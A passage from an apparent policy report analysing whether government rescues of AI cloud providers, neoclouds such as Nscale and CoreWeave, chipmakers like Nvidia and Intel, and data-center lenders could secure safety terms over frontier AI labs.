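A hyperscaler is more likely to provide a rescue than to need one. If a lab fails, a hyperscaler that partly owns it can lose both its investment and the lab's payments for computing. Suppose a hyperscaler has a $60 billion stake in a lab that pays it $20 billion a year for computing. Spending $15 billion to keep the lab operating could be cheaper than replacing that customer, and the hyperscaler might also get the lab's models and researchers.

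Under some of its backstops, Alphabet has to pay a data center's bills if the tenant fails, so it already has a reason to keep the tenant in business. If Alphabet rescued the tenant, the public might pay nothing, but the government would have no rescue contract in which to write safety terms.

The government could still review a purchase. For a large acquisition, the companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait, usually 30 days at first, while officials decide whether to investigate. To stop the deal, officials generally have to persuade a court that it may substantially reduce competition. They can instead settle for conditions, such as a promise to keep renting chips to rival labs. A promise to let CAISI test every model would be hard to justify as a condition, because it wouldn't repair any harm to competition.

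The buyer of a lab near bankruptcy would have another defense. Courts can allow an otherwise unlawful merger if the company being bought can't pay its debts, has little prospect of reorganizing in bankruptcy and has looked in good faith for a less harmful buyer. The weaker the lab, the easier this would be to show. Officials who held up the deal to get safety promises would also risk causing the collapse they wanted to avoid.

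A hyperscaler might avoid buying the lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI lab, and paid about $650 million, largely for a license to its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. A hyperscaler could also lend the lab money or buy non-voting shares, normally without having to notify the merger authorities. Officials can investigate such deals afterwards, but the researchers and models may have moved by then.

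The government would have a stronger bargaining position if the hyperscaler asked it to share the risk. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent about $29 billion against the assets of the investment bank Bear Stearns so that JPMorgan would buy it. A hyperscaler might likewise agree to take over a lab only if the Treasury covered part of the losses on the lab's leases. The Treasury could then require the buyer to keep outside evaluators in the lab and get consent before each release. Those terms would have to bind the parent company by name, because otherwise it could move the researchers into its own lab and leave the acquired one empty.

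Without an inducement, the effect on safety would depend on the buyer. A lab inside Alphabet would no longer have to release a model quickly to cover its immediate costs. But a buyer might remove the lab's existing safeguards. A purchase of OpenAI, for example, could end the foundation committee's power to halt a release, and the new owner might be free to end OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. Officials who cannot require these safeguards could at least ask the buyer to commit to them publicly while it still wants quick approval.

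### How much a strong company can refuse

Suppose the government offered Alphabet a $20 billion loan at 4% when investors would charge 5%. Alphabet would save $200 million a year, which is less than four hours of its revenue. Delaying a new Gemini model by two months could easily cost more. Alphabet would therefore turn down a loan that let officials delay a release, unless the subsidy was so large that taxpayers would reasonably ask why they were paying it.

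Officials did get strong companies to take rescue money in October 2008, when Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson pressed nine large banks to accept capital at the same time. Wells Fargo's chairman objected that his bank didn't need it. Paulson wanted the strong banks to take part so that accepting the money wouldn't mark a bank as weak. The Treasury kept the terms mild enough for all nine to sign, buying shares that paid a 5% dividend and had almost no voting rights. A government that wanted Microsoft and Alphabet to join an AI rescue would face the same pressure to weaken its safety terms.

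The government could also use its position as a customer, but it buys too little to demand much. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion over several years. Amazon's business now brings in that much cash in about three weeks. The contracts could set security standards for the Pentagon's own work, but no cloud company would give up control of its frontier models to keep its contract.

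Among these four companies, the ones more likely to need money are less able to bind a lab. Alphabet could bind a leading lab, but it can refuse the money. Oracle might accept almost any condition in a crisis, but most of what it could promise concerns its buildings and machines. Officials could get a say over OpenAI's models through Oracle only if OpenAI signed too. Their best chance would be if OpenAI needed lower rent, because they could make Oracle's rescue conditional on OpenAI accepting safety terms in return for the reduction.

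## Judging a rescue of a neocloud

A neocloud is in much the same position as Oracle, but has no software business to fall back on. It fills data centers with chips and relies on a few large customers to pay for them. A government that rescued one would gain some influence over who uses the chips, but very little over the models trained on them.

### How a neocloud borrows

A neocloud usually finds a customer before it buys chips. Once a lab or hyperscaler has signed up for several years of computing, the neocloud sets up a special purpose vehicle, which pledges the contract and the future chips to lenders. The lenders generally release the money as the hardware is installed. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes this arrangement, known as a delayed-draw loan. The customer's fees then repay the loan.

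Nscale, a young London company, has borrowed this way in Texas. It describes a loan of up to $1.85 billion to a vehicle called Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, which will spend the money mainly on Nvidia chips and the equipment around them. Nscale loses money, but the loan has an investment-grade rating, probably in large part because the tenant is Microsoft. Microsoft has contracted for about 104,000 chips at a Texas campus, according to National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*.

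CoreWeave borrows on a much larger scale and owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. It has borrowed against a contract with Meta, so those lenders depend both on Meta paying and on CoreWeave keeping the machines running. It is now planning another loan backed by customer contracts. Dina reports that early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what CoreWeave's junk bonds pay. Lenders evidently trust the customers and the collateral far more than they trust CoreWeave.

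A rescue would therefore help different creditors depending on which company received the money. Money paid to a special purpose vehicle would protect the lenders with a claim on its chips and contracts. Money paid to the parent company would first help the holders of its junk bonds, who have no such claim.

The risk in these loans is easiest to see after the first contract ends. Suppose a neocloud buys $3 billion of chips with $2.4 billion of borrowed money, at 9% interest over five years (the figures are invented). It owes $617 million a year. A lab rents the chips for $1 billion a year, and running them costs $200 million a year. But the lab's contract lasts only three years, and when it leaves, the neocloud still owes about $1.1 billion.

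| Rent from the next tenant | Yearly rent | Left after running costs | Left after the loan payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1 billion | $800 million | $183 million |
| 20% lower | $800 million | $600 million | −$17 million |
| 57% lower | $430 million | $230 million | −$387 million |

The last row uses the fall in H100 rents that Feeley cited. A drop of only about 18% would leave the neocloud short.

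### Why neoclouds may fail early

CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter was $207 million, about 25% of its interest bill. That comparison understates its ability to pay interest, because operating income subtracts depreciation on its chips, which took no cash that quarter. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers over the following three months. Those payments help it build, but they also make the customers creditors, so a lab that paid in advance could lose money as well as computing if CoreWeave failed.

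In late 2025 CoreWeave had no major debts falling due until 2028, according to Briefly's *3 Things We Learned from CoreWeave's Blowout Q3 Earnings*. The loan it closed in August 2026 runs until about 2031. A more immediate danger than repayment is that CoreWeave has to keep raising money for new chips while it pays for the old ones. If lenders stopped lending, it could cut its orders and live on income from existing contracts for a time, but it might then be unable to deliver computing it had already promised.

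Neoclouds also have few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, before Meta and OpenAI became large customers. Nscale's business is even more concentrated. Its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic were worth up to $88.4 billion of a total $103.4 billion in August 2026, or 85%, based on figures in Rijo's *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026). A single customer could ruin such a company by leaving or demanding lower rent.

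Whether the chips will hold their value is less certain. Todorova (2026) notes that much of the lending is based on the chips staying useful for five or six years, though newer models keep arriving. So far the market has favored the lenders. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that even its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026). Intrator has an obvious interest in saying so, but the company's growing backlog is consistent with his claim. Still, this is weak evidence of how the chips would hold their value in a slump, when many neoclouds would be looking for tenants at once.

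CoreWeave doesn't appear close to failure. Nscale is more exposed, because most of its business has yet to be built. Of its $105.8 billion in contracts in November, only about $6.4 billion was active. Its debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September, and its campus for Anthropic needs at least another $30 billion, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026).

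### What happens to the computers in a bankruptcy

A neocloud can go bankrupt without turning off its machines. When an American company files for reorganization, the law immediately stops most creditors from seizing its property. The company can keep operating while it looks for a buyer or negotiates with its lenders to reduce what it owes. It can also choose which unfinished contracts to keep, subject to the court's approval, and a customer usually can't cancel just because the company has filed.

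Creditors have good reason to keep a paying tenant. In the example above, the lab's rent exceeds the running costs by $800 million a year, and switching the machines off would lose that money. In a slump, the old contract would probably also pay more than any new tenant would offer. Lenders who took over the chips would have the same reasons to keep the lab as a tenant, and would probably look for another company to operate the chips.

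An insolvent operator can keep its data centers open during bankruptcy, but a court won't necessarily make it go on serving a customer at a loss. Core Scientific, which mined bitcoin and housed other companies' mining machines, kept its data centers open through 13 months of bankruptcy from December 2022 and later became an important landlord to CoreWeave. But early in the case it switched off more than 37,000 machines belonging to the crypto lender Celsius, which had refused to pay its full power costs.

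The computers are therefore most at risk when the tenant has stopped paying or the data center isn't finished. An unfinished site earns no rent, and bankruptcy can't supply the billions needed to complete it. A rescue of Nscale would mostly pay for computing capacity that doesn't exist yet, so it would be closer to a construction subsidy than to saving a working service.

The government could lend to a neocloud that has filed for bankruptcy and needs cash to stay open. A court can allow such a loan to be repaid before many older debts, and the lender can set a budget, a deadline for a sale and conditions on the buyer. The Treasury lent General Motors about $30 billion this way in 2009, and within six weeks a new company owned mostly by the government bought the usable parts of the business. A similar loan to a neocloud could keep the machines running while the earlier lenders took their losses.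 It would also give officials a say in who bought the machines, which an emergency loan before bankruptcy might not.

Speed is the main argument for rescuing a neocloud before it files for bankruptcy. A lab in the middle of a training run may fear even a short interruption, and its lawyers can't be sure how a judge will treat a computing contract that is partly a lease and partly a service. A government could reduce that risk by promising the bankruptcy loan in advance, on condition that the neocloud files first.

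### What the owner of a leased cluster controls

Owning the machines doesn't give the owner control over the customer's work. Large customers often lease a whole cluster, a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one task. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* (2026). SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing lab, so Anthropic is unlikely to have signed if SpaceX could read its models.

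In a lease like this, the tenant typically installs its own software and decides what runs. The operator may see power use, data traffic and broken parts, but, like a hyperscaler, it would learn little about the model.

Smaller customers may rely on the neocloud for software as well as computing power. In 2025 CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, whose software records the progress of training runs. In July 2026 Nscale announced a $1.65 billion deal to buy Anyscale, which helps customers spread work across many chips, according to 杨 (2026), in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*. Such tools can hold much more information about a customer's work than an electricity meter can. But a lab can use other software, and probably would if a government rescue turned the neocloud's tools into a way of monitoring it.

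A government could still order a neocloud it owned to turn off a tenant's chips. Unless the lease allowed this, the tenant could sue, as a hyperscaler's customer could. For a neocloud, the order would also cut off the income that repays its loans, pushing it toward the default that the rescue was meant to prevent.

A neocloud fails the control test for this reason, even if the government buys all of it. The government could influence the lab only through a pass-through condition. The lab doesn't need to accept one during its lease, unless it wants something in return, such as lower rent.

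### Nscale and its private guarantor

Nvidia's deal with Nscale is an example of what a supporter can get from a neocloud. Nvidia agreed to pay up to $860.3 million on a lease in Texas if Nscale didn't. In return it received two sets of warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. It can use the second set only if Nscale defaults.

The first warrants pay Nvidia for taking the risk, since they become valuable if Nscale does well. The second set would let Nvidia claim more of the company after a default, when the shares might be worth very little. Neither set gives Nvidia a say over what Microsoft does with Nscale's computers. Nvidia owns more than 5% of Nscale, according to 杨, but Rijo reports that its shares are a non-voting class that no one else will hold.

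A government that copied this deal might profit but would gain no influence over model development. The second set of warrants is still a useful precedent because it gives the guarantor new rights upon default. A government could ask for something better than shares at that point, such as the right to approve the next operator and the next tenant.

Nvidia discussed a right of that kind in October 2026, in talks about a much larger project. Anthropic had agreed to rent about 460 megawatts of computing for six years at Monarch, Nscale's campus in West Virginia (The Next Web, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*). Microsoft and Google had both turned down the deal (The Next Web, *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*, 2026). Nscale didn't have the money to build the capacity, and Anthropic could withdraw if the financing wasn't in place by a deadline.

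The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reported that Nvidia might guarantee some of the debt, probably more than $5 billion. The guarantee would cover the value of the building, not the chips or Anthropic's rent. According to Dina's *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (2026), if Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take charge of the site and help to sell it and rent it out again. Nvidia would then have some influence over who got the computing power, but still none over how that company tested its models.

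The talks had not led to an announced guarantee by early December. Nscale's amended prospectus of November 12 disclosed that Nvidia had committed $2 billion to a separate round of convertible financing (debt that can turn into shares), twice the amount first disclosed. But Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same day, and investors expected Nvidia to make fewer deals, so Nscale had less reason to be confident of further funding from it.

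If the US government gave the guarantee instead, Nscale would sign for it, and Anthropic would benefit by getting its building. Officials might then ask Anthropic to accept a government veto over its new models. Anthropic could refuse, let the deadline pass and look for computing elsewhere. The contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, less than 6% of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, so losing it would inconvenience Anthropic but would hardly threaten its survival.

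If Anthropic left, the building would have no tenant and the government's guarantee would be much more likely to cost money. Pressing Anthropic harder would therefore make the rescue riskier. Officials would have more leverage during a capacity shortage, when 460 megawatts might be difficult to replace. But a neocloud is more likely to need rescuing in a slump, when tenants have plenty of alternatives.

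Officials could try to make the guarantee conditional on safety terms agreed before they offer any money. Anthropic might accept modest terms, especially if they matched what it already did voluntarily. That could turn a promise about outside testing into a contractual duty for the six years of the lease, which would be a real gain. But Anthropic would be unlikely to sign anything more burdensome than switching to another provider.

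### What a rescue could secure

#### Reports on large customers

A rescued neocloud could tell the government who rents large clusters, how many chips they use and for how long. Such reporting resembles the duties proposed for bigger cloud companies, but it could be especially useful at a neocloud with many little-known customers. The government would learn less from Nscale, whose prospectus already names the two tenants behind most of its contracts.

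Existing contracts may require the neocloud to keep some of this information confidential. A rescue agreement could apply to new leases straight away, and to old ones when the tenant renewed them or asked for a change. To get reports on every customer at once, officials would probably need a law or a lawful order.

#### Computing time for safety research

The government could also take part of its payment in computing time. If a neocloud with 100,000 chips set aside 2% of them for public research, that would provide 2,000 chips, or about 17.5 million chip-hours a year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that time would be worth about $44 million. In a slump, when many chips might be idle, providing it could cost the neocloud far less.

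Officials could share out the new computing capacity through the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that began as a pilot in January 2024 and already gives researchers access to computing. Part of the capacity could go to research on detecting deception in models or on making safety training harder to remove.

The researchers would mostly have to use models whose weights anyone can download, because they would need a lab's permission to use its unreleased models. The neocloud also needs spare computing capacity, which it won't have if one tenant has leased the entire cluster. A rescue contract could reserve a share of whatever capacity the neocloud next builds or leases out again.

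#### Consent over the next tenant

The most useful right would be to approve who takes over the capacity when a tenant leaves or the site is sold. Officials could reject a company with poor security, or require any new tenant to let outsiders test the models it trains there. A new tenant has no existing lease to protect it from these terms. This is the only point at which a neocloud rescue could give the government enforceable influence over model development without reopening an old contract.

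The right would cover only work done on those machines. A lab could train a model elsewhere and use the neocloud just to serve customers, or rent from another provider that had no safety terms. The terms would also reduce the rent. If the best bidder offered $900 million a year without them, and the best bidder willing to accept them offered $800 million, they would cost $100 million a year, which officials should count as part of the price of the rescue.

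If a golden share gave the government the right to approve asset sales only at the parent company, creditors of the special purpose vehicle that owns the chips might seize and sell them without the government's consent. To prevent this, the lenders would have to sign the agreement too, or the government would have to hold the right in the vehicle itself. The right should also cover the building and its power connection, because five-year-old chips may be nearly worthless, but a site with hundreds of megawatts of electricity can house the next generation of chips.

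Requiring the government's consent to a distress sale could also keep the sale from strengthening the largest companies. A hyperscaler with its own AI lab would be a natural buyer of a bankrupt neocloud's data centers, and another lab that rents them might then be renting from a competitor. A rescue contract could require the buyer to honor that lab's lease, or to keep some capacity open to smaller developers and public researchers.

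### When another government saves a local operator

A government outside the United States could rescue a neocloud it considers national and find that the company's tenants are American. Nscale, for example, has a 108-megawatt project at Narvik, in northern Norway. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) lists banks and Export Finance Norway, the state's export lender, among those involved in the project's $790 million loan. Microsoft is the tenant and agreed in April 2026 to add more than 30,000 Nvidia chips to its lease there, according to 杨.

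If the Norwegian state took over the Narvik data center, it would receive Microsoft's rent. It might preserve local jobs and reserve some future capacity for Norwegian universities. It would have no more say over Microsoft's models than Nscale has now. The state could order the site to shut down under Norwegian law, but Microsoft could move the work to another country and keep any weights it had copied.

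Britain would face another problem because much of Nscale's planned business is abroad. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* calls the company a key part of the British government's AI growth strategy. But the Anthropic contract accounts for about 42% of Nscale's contracted business, and the computers for it would be in West Virginia. Nscale had also announced plans for more than 23,000 chips at Loughton, in Essex, by early 2027, but Todorova treats that as one of several announcements that don't match reality.

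If British ministers rescued the parent company, their money could easily end up supporting American data centers. They could avoid this by lending only to a British subsidiary and releasing each installment once chips were working at a British site. If the purpose was to secure computing for British users, ministers should also require the company to reserve a fixed share of capacity for those users, because an American lab could lease all of a data center in Essex.

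These governments have other ways to influence frontier labs. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models sold there, wherever those models are trained. The EU has this leverage because developers want European customers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the labs, without owning the labs' data centers. Computing power from a rescued neocloud could support more of that testing, but the institute would still need the labs to provide the models.

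## Judging a rescue of a chipmaker

Nvidia makes most of the chips that neoclouds rent out. It also supplies the hyperscalers and, through them, nearly every frontier lab. Google DeepMind depends on it least, because Google designs its own AI chips. A rescue of Nvidia would therefore affect more frontier labs than a rescue of any one lab or cloud provider. It would still fail the control test, because whoever runs the chips decides which models to train on them.

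Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, according to Fortune (2026), but those minority stakes don't let it decide what the labs release. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) acknowledged that it has no physical control of its products after selling them and has to rely on customers and partners to follow export rules.

Nvidia trains some models of its own, including the Nemotron family. A rescue contract could cover those models just as it would cover an AI lab's. But they aren't among the most capable, and Nvidia publishes them for anyone to download, so officials would have no control over them after release.

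Nvidia and Intel, the American chipmakers most likely to come up in a rescue debate, are very different businesses. Nvidia designs chips, pays other companies to make them, and earns so much that it guarantees other firms' obligations. Intel runs its own factories, lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and has already received public support.

### Whether Nvidia could need public money

Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its third quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). That is more than OpenAI's annual revenue.

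Nvidia's main weakness is how much it has promised to buy. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists $279 billion of commitments to suppliers at the end of July, mostly for memory chips and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities it could easily sell. It can cancel or postpone some of the orders, but may have to pay to do so.

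If Nvidia's sales fell to half their level of last summer and stayed there for its next fiscal year (February 2027 to January 2028), it would take in about $192 billion. Its commitments for that year come to about $106 billion, and its operating expenses would be about $34 billion if it cut nothing, which would leave more than $50 billion before tax. It could also stop buying back shares and paying dividends, which together cost $26 billion in a single quarter.

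A real slump would be worse than this example because several problems would occur at once. Customers might pay late. Nvidia's operating cash flow halved between the spring and summer quarters, to $24.1 billion, partly because it gave some large customers longer to pay. Nvidia's stakes in AI labs would also lose value, and its guarantees would fall due when new tenants were hardest to find.

Nvidia's customers are also less varied than they look. Its CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond the hyperscalers, which Estrada (2026) presents as a strong reply to people who fear a bubble. But some of this demand comes from hyperscalers renting from neoclouds, according to Nvidia's own commentary. If Microsoft cut back, sales to both groups would suffer.

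Even so, Nvidia fails the test of need by a wide margin. A 10% stake would also cost about $490 billion at the average price Nvidia paid for its own shares in early summer.

### How the Ohio guarantee works

Nvidia's guarantees could cost it at most $118 billion, up $9.5 billion from the previous quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that covers leases at PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio. Much of the rest supports neoclouds such as Nscale.

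SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus, and an affiliate of OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. OpenAI also owns shares in SB Energy. Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy when it signed the guarantee in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had earlier discussed guaranteeing about $250 billion. The final guarantee covers about 4.25 gigawatts of computing, roughly half the campus.

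#### What triggers a payment

Nvidia published a form of the contract alongside its August report, with many terms blacked out. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI's affiliate becomes insolvent or stops paying, and only if SB Energy also has the right to end the lease and intends to do so.

Before that, SB Energy has to warn Nvidia, which can pay the missed rent itself and keep the lease alive. If it doesn't, it gets time to check the facts and then chooses among five options:

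- take over the lease, or name another company to do so
- have SB Energy look for a new tenant
- have SB Energy put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- postpone the choice for up to a year while covering certain costs

#### What Nvidia would pay

Each lease has a guaranteed minimum value, which falls over time. Nvidia pays roughly the difference between that value and what a replacement lease or sale brings in, according to the filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026). SB Energy must also seek payment from OpenAI and any insurance at the same time, and whatever it collects reduces the most Nvidia can owe.

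The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026) separates the rent from the buildings a little too sharply. The buildings' value determines the main payment, but Nvidia says its guarantee covers defined portions of lease and power payments. If Nvidia postponed its choice for a year, it would be paying some of the tenant's bills.

#### When the cover starts and ends

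The guarantee takes effect for each of the nine construction phases when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects the first lease to begin in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028, and it owes no shortfall payment until the building is ready for use. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November that the project's financing, land, power and computing purchases must be under way before Nvidia's support applies, according to Technopolis News. SB Energy and its lenders therefore bear most of the construction risk.

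The cover ends after 20 years, or sooner if OpenAI earns a strong enough credit rating, provides a guarantee from a highly rated bank, or ends the lease as its terms allow. It also shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe, because the Ohio leases, which account for 89% of the maximum, hadn't started.

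#### What OpenAI's promise to reimburse is worth

OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for anything it pays out. But The State of AI points out that Nvidia pays only if OpenAI is insolvent or has failed to pay. The contract also ranks Nvidia's claim against OpenAI behind the landlord's. The promise could still have some value if OpenAI missed payments while temporarily short of cash, or if it came through bankruptcy with a profitable business. A government that guaranteed a lab's lease should ask for the same promise but assume in its cost estimate that it will recover very little.

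If Nvidia couldn't meet its guarantee and the government gave it the money, the cash would go to SB Energy and then mostly to SB Energy's lenders. By then, OpenAI would have lost the lease or be about to lose it, so the payment would give officials no new influence over OpenAI's models.

### What Nvidia got in return

The campus must use Nvidia's computing equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. OpenAI, the tenant, accepted this pass-through condition even though SB Energy gets Nvidia's guarantee. The condition concerns equipment, but it shows that a guarantor can get a frontier lab to give up some freedom in return for a building.

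Nvidia expects to earn $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of chips installed there. It also obtained several rights that a public guarantor could adapt.

| Nvidia's right | A comparable right for a government |
|---|---|
| Only Nvidia equipment at the campus for 20 years | Outside testing of every model trained there, for the length of the lease |
| No changes to the lease without Nvidia's written consent | No changes that weaken the safety terms |
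| If the tenant defaults, Nvidia can choose who takes over the lease | Approval of the next tenant's security and testing |
| An option to support the rest of the campus later | No support for later phases until the lab has kept its promises |

Officials shouldn't assume that a lab would accept safety terms as readily as OpenAI accepted exclusivity. OpenAI already planned to use a lot of Nvidia's equipment, so it probably gave up little by agreeing. Exclusivity is also easy to check, since anyone allowed into the building can see whose equipment is in it. A promise to delay a dangerous model could cost a lab billions of dollars, and the two sides might disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

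OpenAI also had more at stake in the Ohio campus than Anthropic had in its negotiations with Nscale. OpenAI has plans and commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. The first part of the campus accounts for about 35% of that, a much larger share than the Nscale contract represents for Anthropic. A government guarantee would have the best chance of binding a lab on a project that large before construction, when the lab can't get the building without the guarantee.

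If OpenAI broke a safety promise, the government should keep its guarantee on finished buildings and withhold it from the next phase. Canceling the whole guarantee would hurt the lenders for something they couldn't control, and they would charge more for that risk from the start. Withholding it from the next phase would give a lab halfway through a nine-phase campus a strong reason to keep its promises. But officials would have less influence as the campus neared completion, so they should also write a fee or other penalty into the lab's own agreement.

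The safety terms should also last for a fixed period. If a government tied them to Nvidia's guarantee, they could lapse early, because the guarantee can end if OpenAI's credit improves. The published contract sets a separate 20-year minimum for the equipment term.

The US government already has some bargaining power at PORTS-Pike without guaranteeing anything. Part of the campus is on federal land, and the government will own the gas plant that supplies most of its electricity. The public commitments in the August announcement by Nvidia (2026) and its partners cover jobs, the electricity grid and an $80 million community fund, but not testing of the models that OpenAI might train there. Officials could ask for that testing when OpenAI or SB Energy next needs more land or electricity.

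### The government's stake in Intel

The government's deal with Intel in August 2025 is the closest thing to a recent American rescue of a chipmaker. The government agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares, about 9.9% of the company, for $20.47 each, when Intel's stock was trading at $24.80. The total price of $8.9 billion came from money already set aside for Intel. About $5.7 billion was unpaid grants for chip factories, and $3.2 billion was for a program to make secure chips for the military.

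The government gave up most of the control that its voting shares in Intel could have provided. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, and it got no board seat or special right to information. The golden share in U.S. Steel cost nothing and carries much stronger rights, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to the influence it brings.

The government also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the factories, because the government could then buy shares cheaply at the other shareholders' expense, but it can't prevent a sale.

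The deal gave the government no say over who buys Intel's chips or how buyers use them. It also removed some earlier conditions, including the government's rights to reclaim grants Intel had already received and to share in its profits. Officials wanted to keep advanced manufacturing in the United States, so these omissions don't show that they sought safety terms and failed to get them. Such terms would have covered little of frontier AI anyway, because labs train mostly on chips that Intel neither designs nor makes.

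The stake did well at first as an investment. Intel's shares were worth about $37 each at the end of 2025, so the full stake would have been worth around $16 billion. The shares don't expire, and the warrant runs until August 2030. But a higher share price doesn't give the government more rights, and it strengthens Warren's concern about leniency.

### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

On November 12, 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Technopolis News described him as "ousted", so it isn't clear how voluntary the resignation was. Kress took over temporarily, and about 197,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed a petition to bring Huang back. Nvidia reinstated him later that month, after input from senior US officials.

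No rescue contract had given those officials a role in choosing Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia has good reason to listen to them anyway, because it needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in China and several other countries. The episode is evidence that officials can get a chipmaker to listen to them about its most important decisions without spending public money.

It doesn't show that the officials decided the outcome. The petition also called for Huang's return, and the board may have wanted him back for business reasons. It is also easier to persuade a company to reinstate a popular founder than to accept a costly restriction. In August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan stayed, and two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government a stake in the company.

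Huang might now be more willing to do officials favors, but by supporting his return they may have shown how much they depend on Nvidia, which could give him influence over them. The more important limit for AI safety is that Nvidia's chief executive has no authority over what OpenAI or Anthropic releases.

### Conditions on the chips themselves

A government that rescued a chipmaker could still attach terms to its products, as export licenses already do. According to Nvidia's August report, licenses to sell its H200 chip to certain Chinese customers require the chips to be inspected in the United States before shipment. The chips then incur a 25% tariff. Other licenses limit foreign companies' ability to offer large clusters as a service. A rescue could extend similar terms to sales within the United States, which export licenses don't cover.

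#### Sales records

The government could require the chipmaker to list its large buyers and how many chips each received. The list might reveal that a developer was preparing a very large training run that officials didn't know about. But Nvidia warns in its accounts that the company buying its chips may not be the final customer, and that the chips may be shipped to a different location from the buyer's. For example, a server maker may buy them for a neocloud that rents them to a lab. Buyers would therefore have to report resales and leases too.

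#### Location checks

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server whose location is known. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Ohio gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server and can't be in China. A slow answer is less informative, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. The method also fails if someone steals the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

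The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In its August 2026 report, Nvidia still listed chip tracking as a possible government requirement, along with a mechanism that would slow or disable a chip after unauthorized use. Nvidia argues that such features could create security weaknesses, and it has a commercial reason to oppose them. Chinese officials have already questioned whether its chips contain hidden controls, which Nvidia denies. But the security concern is reasonable, since an attacker who took over a shutdown system could turn off hospitals' computers as well as an AI lab's.

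#### Priority in allocation

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill on renting chips through the cloud, was still before Congress when Nvidia filed its August report.

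A rescue contract could use priority differently, by requiring Nvidia to fill orders from labs that accept outside testing before any others. During a shortage, a lab that refused might wait many months for its chips, so the requirement could put pressure on several labs at once. That is the best argument for seeking influence over AI safety through a chipmaker. But as with a neocloud, the rescue would probably come in a slump, when chips were plentiful and priority was worth nothing. Labs that refused testing could also use secondhand chips or the ones Google and Amazon design.

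The government could go further and forbid Nvidia from selling to any lab that lacks a testing agreement. That would make Nvidia the enforcer of a safety regulation, and it would lose sales whenever it enforced the rule strictly. A law that applied directly to labs would also cover those using other companies' chips.

All three conditions govern who has computing power. Suppose two labs each run 100,000 identical chips in Texas. One delays a model after finding that it deceives its testers, and the other releases a similar model without checking for deception. Their sales records and location checks would be the same, and both would have had the same place in line. Officials would need access to the models and test results to tell the labs apart. Sales records could still help officials decide where to look, especially if Congress passed a licensing law such as Schiff's MONITOR Act and they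 had to find developers who hadn't applied for a license.

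## Judging a rescue of lenders and bondholders

Lenders and bondholders are even less involved in developing frontier models than chipmakers are. They may have a claim on the building where a lab trains its models, but they have no staff there and no say over the lab's work. They are also the people officials would most likely protect in a sudden panic. In an AI slump, a government could spend more on data-center debt than on any single company and gain no influence over model development.

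### Who holds the debt

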